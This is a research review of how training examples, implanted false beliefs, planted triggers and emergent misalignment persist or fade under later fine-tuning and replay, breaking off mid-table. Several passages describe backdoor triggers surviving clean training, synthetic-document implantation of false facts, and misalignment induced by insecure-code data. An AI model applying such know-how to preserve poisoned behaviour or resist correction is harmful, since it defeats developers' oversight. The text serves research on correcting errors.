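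Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, wanted to distinguish training examples that are hard to learn because they are mislabelled, because they belong to a rare type, or because their type is complicated. They split a dataset at random into halves A and B, trained a network on A until it predicted every label in A, and then trained it on B alone. The second-split forgetting time of an example in A is the epoch of training on B after which the network never again gives that example its original label. A mislabelled example is therefore forgotten when the network stops giving it the wrong label it was trained on.

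One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 10% of the labels in each half changed to a random wrong class. During training on B, the network quickly forgot the wrong labels from A but kept many of the correct ones to the end. Forgetting time separated mislabelled from correctly labelled photographs with an AUC of 0.94. This AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled photograph ranks as forgotten earlier than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, and 0.5 is chance. The epoch at which the network had first learned each photograph for good gave an AUC of only 0.74.

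The paper states that early forgetting was a better sign of a wrong label than the alternatives on every dataset, but its table shows exceptions. On CIFAR-10, the network's average confidence during the first stage did slightly better (0.947 against 0.938). On CIFAR-100, the number of first-stage epochs in which the network was right also did better (0.899 against 0.865).

Maini and colleagues also tried the method on text. They fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative, training it first on one half of the data and then on the other. They list ten sentences that the model had forgotten by the third epoch of training on the second half, and all ten had wrong labels. "Lacks depth", for instance, was labelled positive. The list doesn't show what share of all the wrong labels the model forgot early.

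Being hard to learn did not by itself make an example easy to forget. When the researchers combined photographs with much simpler images of handwritten digits, the network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled ones but retained them far longer. In another test, some subgroups had 500 images and others as few as 32, but subgroup size hardly affected how long the network took to forget them.

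### The argument from a linear model

To explain the pattern, Maini and colleagues analysed a linear model, which represents each example as a list of numbers x with a label y of +1 or −1. It multiplies x by a list of weights w and predicts the sign of the result. Each training step adds a positive multiple of yᵢxᵢ to the weights for every example i, and the multiple is larger for examples on which the model does badly. After training on B, the score of an old example x from A is

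w_A · x + Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The term w_A · x is the score left over from training on A. The sum runs over the examples in B, each αᵢ is positive, and xᵢ · x measures how much the later example xᵢ has in common with the old example x.

Suppose the old example is a photograph of a cat labelled "dog". B contains many other photographs of cats, which all overlap with this one and have the right label. Their terms in the sum have the same sign, so they all push the score towards "cat".

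An old example may instead be correctly labelled but belong to a rare group with no members in B. In the simplified model, different groups share no features, so its overlaps with the examples in B are random noise and mostly cancel. If every α is 1, 100 later cats that each have an overlap of 1 with the mislabelled cat move its score by 100. If 1,000 unrelated examples each have an overlap of about 0.1 with the rare example, positive or negative at random, they typically move its score by only about 3, and are as likely to strengthen the old prediction as to weaken it.

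Maini and colleagues prove that, with high probability, at some point in the second stage the model has corrected the mislabelled example and still gets the rare one right. If training continues indefinitely, the model converges to a solution that depends only on B, and its prediction for the rare example is then close to random. Examples from a complicated group stay correct because B contains others like them.

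This argument implies that a correct label should fade as quickly as a wrong one if later data contradict it, and that a wrong label should last if later data never contradict it. One of the paper's experiments illustrates the first case. A network trained to tell horses from aeroplanes soon forgot the correct labels for aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses against the sky, because it had come to rely on the background and most of the later images supported that shortcut.

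Experiments on language models fit the same account. A model can keep responding to a planted trigger after training on a lot of clean text that never contains it, but training on correct answers to prompts with the trigger quickly weakens the response. The result is harder to extend to a habit such as writing insecure code. The wrong labels in the image experiments were random, so the network had to memorise each one separately, whereas a model can learn a single general rule from thousands of insecure answers.

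How much a network forgets also depends on the learning rate. Maini and colleagues report that a network trained at a very low rate can learn B without forgetting A, and that one trained at a very high rate may forget everything. In either case, the order of forgetting would be little help in identifying which examples were wrong.

### Plausible and implausible falsehoods

The linear argument implies that a false claim should last longer if later text rarely bears on it. Later text will seldom contradict a made-up detail about a golfer's career, but a false law of gravity conflicts with much of the physics in a model's training text. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied how firmly a model holds both kinds of claim, though mostly by arguing with it rather than training it further.

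They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims fell into four groups by plausibility:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
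| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Slocum and colleagues then challenged the claims in three ways. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should rely on common sense, asked it to find the error in a passage that repeated the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The model maintained most of the claims, often defending them with details from the documents. The egregious claims were less robust. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

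Plausibility also affected how well the initial training worked. The probability that the original model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Egregious claims also needed more varied text. When the researchers cut the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 without changing the amount of training, agreement with one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%, while agreement with the more plausible claims fell only slightly.

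Evidence from model activations supports the same conclusion. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, then trained linear probes to look for a single direction in the activations that separated false statements from true ones. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. A probe may detect a false fact only because of some peculiarity of the synthetic documents, so detection doesn't prove that the model represents the claim as false.

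These challenges don't change the model's weights. An argument in a conversation tests whether the right prompt can bring out an older answer, whereas further training changes how probable each answer is in every conversation. A model could defend a false claim in every argument and still stop making it after training on a hundred corrective examples. Another model might drop the claim as soon as a user disputes it, then repeat it to the next user.

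The evidence on how plausibility affects retention under further training is indirect. De la Fuente and Conmy, like Hu and colleagues, found that behaviour taught through documents lasted better than behaviour taught through sample answers, but neither study varied plausibility. A comparison would also need to start with plausible and implausible claims at equal strength, since plausible ones start out stronger. Plausibility does not always preserve an error's effect either. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, subtle errors lost their effect sooner than obvious ones as the share of correct answers grew.

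### Repeated false text about known facts

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, measured how well a model retains correct knowledge when it trains on falsehoods. They chose 52 well-established facts and paired each with a wrong alternative, such as "tiger" for the fastest animal. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on text in many styles that stated either the true or the false version. The table shows how often the models preferred the false version afterwards.

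| False share of the text | Preference for the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

These results contradict the abstract, which gives a figure of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100% false text. The share of unclear answers stayed between about 25% and 35% throughout, so the models mostly switched from one definite answer to another.

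A model's preference for the correct answer usually held steady over many checkpoints and then flipped abruptly. When all the text was false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 steps, or 100,000 tokens. A correction might produce similar jumps in the other direction. If so, a retention curve averaged over many facts would look smooth even though the model's preference on each fact changed suddenly.

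Common and concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although one would expect facts that appear often in pretraining to resist better. For example, a model that had answered "puck" when asked what hockey players hit changed its answer to "ball". Perhaps the false answers to common questions are familiar words to which the model already assigned a fairly high probability. That would agree with Slocum and colleagues' finding that the original probability of a claim predicts how well it takes hold, but Churina and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their measure is also shallower, because a model can choose "ball" over "puck" without changing anything else it has learned about hockey.

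Copying internal activations from the original model into the retrained one, to test whether the damage was reversible, restored the correct preference for up to 56.8% of the flipped answers. This is weak evidence that the retrained model had kept the facts, because the activations came from the original model, which still had them. The copying worked best in the upper layers, where the original model has already largely computed the answer. A relearning experiment would be a better test because it would depend on what was left in the retrained model.

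### Narrow habits and broad misalignment

A model that learns to write insecure code could in principle be misaligned only when writing code. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anna Soligo and colleagues argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one combination of model and subject. No schedule fitted the bad training data as well as the others while leaving the model better aligned in general, so changing the learning rate during training did not lead the model to a narrow solution. Changing the data can do so. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in a few benign examples, which removed most of the broad misalignment but left the narrow habit in place.

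A behaviour that is easy to learn can also be easy to remove. In the re-alignment experiments, correct health advice removed nearly all of GPT-4o's broad misalignment but was less effective than secure code at reducing the model's habit of writing insecure code. This fits the linear argument, in which almost any correct example counteracts broad misalignment, so broad behaviour should fade sooner under ordinary later training.

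Li and colleagues show that even when misalignment is broad, it is strongest on prompts close to the training data. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured the distance between its activations in the original model and the average activations of the bad training data. They then fine-tuned the model on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and a language model graded the harmfulness of its answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

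The relationship is weaker for single prompts than the figure of −0.73 suggests. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances before calculating it, and they report the layer that gave the best result. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data. This could partly explain the relationship, because open-ended questions leave more room for harmful answers. That objection does not apply to insecure code, where the researchers found no strong link between how open-ended a prompt was and how close it lay to the training data.

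The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. Earlier work had found that models misaligned by different datasets shared nearly the same direction in their activations. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, whose directions had a similarity of 0.77 in one model, but the similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. When they tried to repair the medical model by removing the direction found in the code model, it became more misaligned.

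If different bad datasets produce different kinds of misalignment, a correction that works for one may work less well for another. The distances suggest looking for remaining misalignment on prompts close to the bad data and far from the correct examples, where misalignment would start high and the correct examples would do little to reduce it. The misaligned answers that Dubiński and colleagues found under coding prompts, after training on ordinary chat, fit this pattern. A more direct test would plot separate retention curves for prompts at different distances.

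### Early exposure during pretraining

How long a learned behaviour lasts can depend on when the model first trained on it, even when the timing makes no visible difference at the end of training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 million and one billion parameters in three stages. The smaller models trained on about 10 billion tokens of general web text, then on a special dataset until they stopped improving, and finally on 200 million tokens of other data. In some runs, the researchers also mixed part or all of the special dataset into the first-stage web text.

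The experiments used four sequences of special and later data: music then chemistry, music then instructions, instructions then chemistry, and instructions then music. Retention was measured by the loss on held-out text like the special data, before and after the last stage.

In the main comparison, the special dataset contained 30, 150 or 300 million tokens about music, equivalent to 0.3% to 3% of the web text. After the second stage, the models had almost the same loss on music, regardless of how much of the dataset they had seen in pretraining. After the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more of it in pretraining had a lower loss on music, a difference that testing only at the end of the second stage would have missed.

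*Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the same experiments and is therefore not a replication. Its graph of the main comparison covers losses from about 1.4 to 2.2, so the differences in retention are less than one unit of loss. Neither work converts these differences into the number of questions a model could still answer.

Models with early exposure had also seen more music text in total, which could explain the benefit. To test this, a further experiment gave every model exactly one pass over the music data and varied only the share seen in pretraining. A larger pretraining share raised the loss immediately after the second stage but lowered it after the chemistry training. According to the abstract, the best division is between the extremes. However, the results are described as showing that retention kept improving as the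 pretraining share grew, so an intermediate share seems to be a compromise between immediate performance and retention.

The benefit appeared in all four sequences and across many training settings, and a similar pattern appeared in the larger models. Retention also improved when the second stage included 1% general web text or used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The web text helped less in the larger models.

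Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a small linear network in which two weights multiply to give the strength of each feature. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither can grow, however useful the feature would be. A network pretrained without music therefore has no music features to build on in the second stage. It has to adjust features that it also uses for other subjects, and later training on chemistry overwrites them.

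A small amount of special data early in training can be enough to create the special features. If a feature has strength β in the special data, and these data make up a share α of pretraining, its effective strength in pretraining is αβ. For example, a feature of strength 20 would have an effective strength of 0.4 if the share were 2%. Networks of this kind learn strong features first, so the network learns the feature during pretraining if αβ is large enough. Chemistry text doesn't involve the feature, and later training doesn't change it, much as later training doesn't change a rare example in Maini and colleagues' model.

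The special data in these experiments were not errors. If the same mechanism applies to errors, a mistake that was already in the pretraining data should outlast one that is new to the model. Public code contains many security holes, so fine-tuning on insecure code may strengthen an existing behaviour rather than create one. Invented facts would be entirely new to the model. Nobody has yet compared how long these two kinds of error last under the same correction.

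### The pull of earlier training

Early exposure matters partly because pretraining is so much larger than later training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases a theory of forgetting on this difference in size. It treats a language model as a text compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so fitting new data means fitting some of the older data less well.

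Their theorem states that a model loses fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They call this effect elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more under the same force.

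The proof assumes that the model trains on all the datasets together, but real fine-tuning comes after pretraining. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call the main theoretical limitation. The factor of 1,000 is therefore better treated as a reason to expect a large imbalance than as a prediction of its size in a real model.

The researchers tested two consequences of the idea that models resist leaving their original behaviour. One is that models should be easier to train backwards than forwards. To test this, they saved three copies of a model at successive points of fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forwards) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backwards). Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and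 three datasets, although the gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. The losses were measured on different sets of answers, so the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

The second consequence is that a model should revert faster the further training has moved it. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, or on positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models first trained on more safe answers or positive reviews did better at first, but their performance fell faster and ended up worse. In further tests, the initial fall was steeper for larger models and for models with more pretraining.

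The two-answer calculation can explain a fast fall followed by a slow one, but it cannot explain curves that cross, because a model that starts with a higher probability of the taught answer stays ahead throughout. If more training on good behaviour really leads to a worse result after the same bad data, that training must have changed something that the model's initial score does not measure.

Huang and colleagues propose that the missing factor is how varied the taught answers are. Let S be the probability that the model gives an answer of the taught kind. In the simplest version of their theory, where training on one answer has no effect on the scores of others, a training step changes S in proportion to

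S(1 − S) · [D − S·Σ(qᵢ)² + (1 − S)·Σ(rᵢ)²]

Here D is the pull of the new data, which is close to zero if the data are unrelated to the behaviour. The qᵢ are the probabilities of the individual answers of the taught kind, given that the model produces one of them, and the rᵢ are the corresponding probabilities for all other answers. Training on unrelated data lowers each answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so a single dominant answer loses the most. If the model always uses one stock answer, Σ(qᵢ)² is 1. If it chooses evenly among ten, the sum is 0.1, and the downward push on S is a tenth as strong.

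To test this, the researchers taught two base models to give safe answers, using four datasets that ranged from a fixed template to answers in many styles. They then trained the models on either harmful answers or a general instruction dataset. Models taught with the narrower data lost their safe behaviour faster after either kind of training, although all had started from the same safety level. The researchers tested only two models, and they describe the result only as consistent with their theory because they could not measure the forces directly.

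An error taught in one stock form might fade quickly for the same reason. But Krestnikov's experiments showed that consistent errors compete better with correct answers when the training data contain both, so uniformity could make an error easier to learn and also easier to remove later. No experiment has followed the same errors through both learning and forgetting.

Huang and colleagues' other results support part of Ji and colleagues' account. The pull towards pretraining acted on both safe answers and bad advice. But the length of the first stage made little difference to how quickly models returned to their starting behaviour, which fits less well with the idea that more training leads to a worse final result. Huang and colleagues also point out that this pull cannot by itself explain why models relearned a behaviour faster after a longer first stage.

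*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the elasticity theory and argues that later examples with large gradients do the most to pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. These are the examples whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would have said.

Elasticity would usually help a developer remove a learned error, because a few thousand insecure answers are a small amount of data compared with pretraining and safety training. The same imbalance would make the error harder to correct if it were already common in the pretraining text. The table lists the factors that affect how long a behaviour lasts.

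| Factor | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Later data contradict the behaviour | Fades sooner | Strong: image classifiers, a proof for linear models, and trigger experiments in language models |
| Later data rarely touch the behaviour | Lasts longer | Strong for planted triggers, moderate for accidental errors |
| The false claim is plausible | Withstands argument better and probably lasts longer | Moderate for argument, only indirect for further training |
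| The behaviour is broad | Fades sooner after correct examples on other subjects | Moderate: several re-alignment and mixing experiments, but the explanation is untested |
| The prompt lies close to the bad data | More misaligned at first and probably for longer | Moderate for the initial effect, indirect for retention |
| The model met similar data in pretraining | Lasts longer | Moderate: two model sizes and four sequences, but no errors |
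| The first training used uniform answers | Fades sooner | Weak to moderate: two models and safe behaviour only |
| The first training lasted longer | Returns faster when taught again, with mixed results on how fast it fades | Moderate for the return, weak for the fading |
| The model is larger or had more pretraining | Falls faster at first, then more slowly | Weak: Ji and colleagues tested models of up to seven billion parameters |

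## How the later training data and method affect retention

A developer usually can't change how a model learned an error, but can choose the data and method for later training. Nearly all research on these choices aims to protect abilities the developer wants to keep. The methods work the same way whether the earlier learning was right or wrong, so they may also preserve errors. Someone correcting a model that writes insecure code, for example, wants to remove that flaw without damaging the model's general programming ability.

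### Replay of pretraining text

Replay mixes earlier training data into later training. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much of it a model needs. They pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 other kinds of text, including emails, mathematics problems and code from GitHub. Pretraining text made up between zero and 5% of the fine-tuning mixture. For each of 1,500 runs, they took the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out fine-tuning text and measured forgetting as the rise in its loss on pretraining text. The results fit the formula

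L_after = L_before + A · D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

where D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters and p the share of pretraining text in the mixture. The researchers fitted the other constants separately for each kind of text. More fine-tuning data increases forgetting, and a larger model reduces it. Replay has the same effect as enlarging the model. For GitHub code, B is 1,512, so 1% replay multiplies N by about 16.

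For a model with 109 million parameters fine-tuned on nine million tokens of GitHub code, the formula predicts that loss on pretraining text rises by 0.26 without replay and by 0.09 with 1% replay. About 0.05 of each increase is the constant E, which replay does not reduce. Bethune and colleagues attribute E to the fixed learning rate they used in fine-tuning, which undoes some of the benefit of lowering the rate at the end of pretraining.

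By the paper's own formula, 1% replay prevents much but not all of the forgetting of the pretraining set, although the abstract states that it prevents forgetting. The benefit varies with the fine-tuning data. Replay divides the formula's middle term by about 28 for mathematics problems, which differ greatly from the pretraining text, but only by about two for Wikipedia, which resembles it.

Replaying pretraining data at a rate of 1% takes little text. One run reached its best checkpoint after about 1,800 steps, each with 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That makes 59 million tokens, of which about 590,000 came from the pretraining data. The models that used this batch size had read at least 5.1 billion tokens in pretraining, so the replayed text was roughly 0.01% of that or less. The replayed text does need some variety, because when the researchers limited the supply of pretraining text and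 fine-tuned for a long time, the model saw the same passages repeatedly, overfitted to them and got worse at predicting other pretraining text.

None of the models in these runs had learned an error. If a model learned to write insecure code in fine-tuning, replaying pretraining text from before the error should not reinforce it much, apart from the security holes in public code. Replaying the fine-tuning dataset would reinforce it more, because that dataset contains the insecure answers.

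### Replay text that the model writes itself

Many developers have no access to the pretraining data of the model they fine-tune. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, used text sampled from the model instead. They froze a copy of the model before fine-tuning, generated text from it and added a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on new data + λ · replay loss

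The constant λ sets how strongly the second term counts. The replay loss can be the ordinary loss on the generated text, or it can be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

P is the frozen copy's probability distribution over the next token, and Q is the distribution of the model being trained. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical.

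A tiny model learned four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. It forgot the earlier tasks without replay but retained them all with self-generated replay. The KL penalty also almost eliminated forgetting when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. In that experiment, training with the ordinary loss on another model's pretraining text caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest this happened because the model had to learn the unfamiliar text as well as Verilog.

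Even the best replay cannot prevent forgetting in a model with no spare capacity. Earlier research estimates that language models store two to four bits per parameter, so a model with six million parameters would hold between 1.5 and 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues pretrained one model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter and another on about 17,000, then trained both on Spanish with the KL penalty. The lightly trained model learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model got worse at English when it improved at Spanish, whatever value of λ the researchers used. This lower bound on forgetting may not matter for models in ordinary use. Most of the experiments involved models with at most 46 million parameters, and the researchers inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring it.

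Replay also made a high learning rate safer. Without it, fast fine-tuning increased forgetting, as in Rofin and colleagues' experiments.

Self-generated replay could preserve the error in a model that already writes insecure code, though nobody has measured this risk. The generated text may contain insecure code, and the KL penalty would then hold the model to its old probabilities for the tokens that the correction should change. How much this matters would depend on how often the error appears in the samples. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama with only the marker that begins a document, and it produced text like a medical abstract, an article about Cinderella and a Python script. A habit tied to users' coding requests might rarely show up in such samples. Still, a copy of the model saved before the bad fine-tuning would be a safer source of replay text.

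*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also replays the model's own outputs, but over a series of tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost an average of 13.93 points on earlier tasks without replay, 2.29 points with 1% replay and 0.65 points with 10%. Replaying low-scoring examples did worse than ordinary replay, so the quality of the examples seems to matter too. A developer who already scores the examples could use the scores to remove incorrect ones, provided that the scoring detects them.

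### Varied and repeated later examples

The wording of later data affects forgetting even when its subject is unrelated to what the model learned before. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B invented facts one at a time, such as that a metal called zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught some facts by repeating a single statement in two formats, and others with 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and practical consequences.

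After training on 20 facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones when all the training used repeated statements, and 46% when it all used varied examples. For a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

To separate the effects of the earlier and later teaching, the researchers taught the model one original fact and then ten others, in every combination of the two styles. They repeated this for 24 original facts with three random seeds each. The table shows how often the model still answered questions about the original fact correctly.

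| Teaching of the original fact | Ten later facts, repeated | Ten later facts, varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied later examples raised retention by an average of 37.6 percentage points. The style in which the model had learned the original fact made no clear difference. The second result may hold only for single facts, since Huang and colleagues found that safe behaviour lasted longer when models had first learned it from varied answers.

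Variety may help retention mainly by changing the weights less. Twenty-four steps on one sentence push the weights in much the same direction each time, while steps on different sentences partly cancel out. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the size of the weight change. Even with varied examples, the model's average score on 100 unrelated test questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after it was taught 20 facts.

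The model retained traces of many facts it could no longer recall. In 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs, it failed every question about a fact, yet the sentence stating that fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact taught later. The newer facts seem to have replaced the older ones in the model's answers without removing them from its weights. This evidence is indirect because it relies on the probability of only one sentence per fact.

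A developer who trains a model to stop writing insecure code by repeating one secure example could therefore see other errors disappear too, and mistake general damage for a thorough correction. Varied secure examples should do less damage to the model's other knowledge, and for the same reason should remove fewer errors on subjects the correction doesn't cover.

### Training on the model's own answers

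Reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, meaning answers the model generates as it trains, whereas supervised fine-tuning normally uses answers from people or other models. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared the two on four Llama and Qwen models. Their supervised fine-tuning used only correct answers from a larger Llama model. Their reinforcement learning used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

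The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. "Gain" is the improvement on the task the model trained on, and "loss" is the average drop on other tasks, both in percentage points.

| New task | Supervised: gain, loss | REINFORCE: gain, loss | GRPO: gain, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
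| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference in forgetting between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the direction of the KL divergence each minimises. Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(target ‖ model), which weights each answer by its probability in the target data. The model must therefore give some probability to every target answer, and that probability may come from answers that reflect older knowledge. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(model ‖ target), which weights answers by the model's own probabilities, so it can shift the answers that are already close to the new task and leave the rest unchanged.

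One experiment used bell curves to compare forgetting under supervised and reinforcement-learning objectives. When a single curve represented everything the model had learned, the reinforcement-learning objective caused slightly more forgetting. When one curve represented old knowledge and a second lay nearer to the new task, the supervised objective drew probability away from the old curve, while the reinforcement-learning objective mostly moved the second curve. Reinforcement learning's advantage shrank as the new task moved further away, and it then began to cause forgetting too.

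GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in more than its data, so the researchers varied its other features separately. Removing the penalty for departing from the original model made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on following instructions. REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't compare answers as GRPO does, also forgot little. But it learned much less on some tasks, and a model that barely changes is likely to forget little.

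The most convincing test used supervised fine-tuning throughout and changed only the source of the answers. Correct answers sampled once from the original model still caused severe forgetting. When the researchers sampled new answers at the start of every epoch, two Qwen models reached similar accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting.

### Objections to the on-policy explanation

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argued that ordinary supervised fine-tuning forgets much less with better settings. They repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting from this method, Llama-3.1-8B trained on general knowledge. With a different learning rate and batch size, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO on the new task and lost almost nothing on the others. In a separate experiment on using software tools, a lower learning rate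 and smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by about one point but reduced the loss on other tasks by more than nine points.

Chen and colleagues tried a lower learning rate in one comparison, but the model learned less, even with more epochs. Joshi and colleagues may have done better because they used smaller batches, which allow more small updates in the same number of epochs.

Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation, an on-policy method introduced in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). A copy of the model with the correct answer in its prompt acts as the teacher. The student generates its own answer without the correct one in its prompt, and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each step. For each method, the researchers chose the settings with the highest sum of gain and retention. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage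 points.

| New task | Supervised: gain, loss | Self-distillation: gain, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6, 1.4 | 37.0, 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5, 2.7 | 28.5, 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3, 9.9 | 26.7, 5.4 |

Self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning perform similarly on science and tool use, but with a loss of at most three points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the bar exam while supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates. On-policy data therefore seem to make retention easier, but they don't seem to be necessary for it.

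Training on the model's own samples is not enough to prevent forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a form of self-distillation caused more forgetting than GRPO over a series of tasks and sometimes collapsed. When O'Neill and colleagues trained on a stream of 20 facts, on-policy distillation retained 27% to 31% of earlier answers and off-policy distillation retained 13%, but plain supervised fine-tuning on varied examples retained 46%.

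The reason for the remaining advantage is unsettled. In a small experiment described in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation changed a model's outputs by almost the same amount, but the model retained 83% of its earlier performance after supervised fine-tuning and 95% after on-policy distillation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning better preserves the internal circuits behind older abilities.

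The style of the answers may also affect retention. According to a simplified model in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), learning a new answer style can disturb what a language model learned before, even when all the answers are correct. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Gemma model forgot much more than a Qwen model after both trained on answers from a larger Qwen model.

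### When the model's own answers contain the error

On-policy data, which the model itself wrote, preserve old behaviour partly because they seldom contradict it. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares such data with ordinary training answers. The ordinary answers contain many tokens to which the model gave a low probability while being confident of a different token. The paper calls these tokens "confident conflicts" and attributes most of the loss of general ability to them.

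Correcting a firmly learned error also creates a confident conflict. If the model nearly always builds database queries insecurely, it will assign low probability to the first secure token and high probability to another. Leaving such tokens out of the loss would protect the insecure habit as well as useful abilities. This is an inference, since the paper concerns general abilities, not learned errors.

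Reinforcement learning has a related problem, because it can favour secure answers only if the model produces some. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt. If each answer has a 90% chance of being insecure, all five will be insecure for 59% of prompts, and GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all score the same. At 99%, this happens for 95% of prompts. Correction also slows near the end, because once only 1% of answers are insecure, 95% of groups contain no insecure answer to penalise.

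In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation under similarly unfavourable conditions. They trained a small Qwen3 model only on mathematics problems that it often got wrong, with a larger Qwen3 model as the teacher in most runs. The teacher predicts the next token after whatever the student has written. If the student has made a mistake, the teacher's prediction continues from that mistake, so the student may learn to continue an incorrect solution more fluently.

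Accuracy fell in all eight configurations that the researchers counted. The same software raised a weaker model's score on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%, so a programming fault is an unlikely cause. The size of the decline is uncertain because the main test had only 30 problems and the untrained student scored anywhere from 40.0% to 46.7% on repeated attempts. The researchers attribute the decline to the reinforcement of errors, but they didn't measure whether particular mistakes became more frequent.

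### Choosing which examples to add

If a developer can add only a few examples to protect a behaviour, the choice of examples matters. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 harmless instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. In a preliminary test, refusals of harmful requests worked better than other kinds of safe answer. The researchers then selected refusals in several ways, including drawing them evenly from different categories of harm and picking those most similar to examples of each category in a separate dataset.

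The table shows the average harmfulness of the model's answers to 700 harmful prompts, on a scale from 0 to 4. Without safety examples, the score was 2.37.

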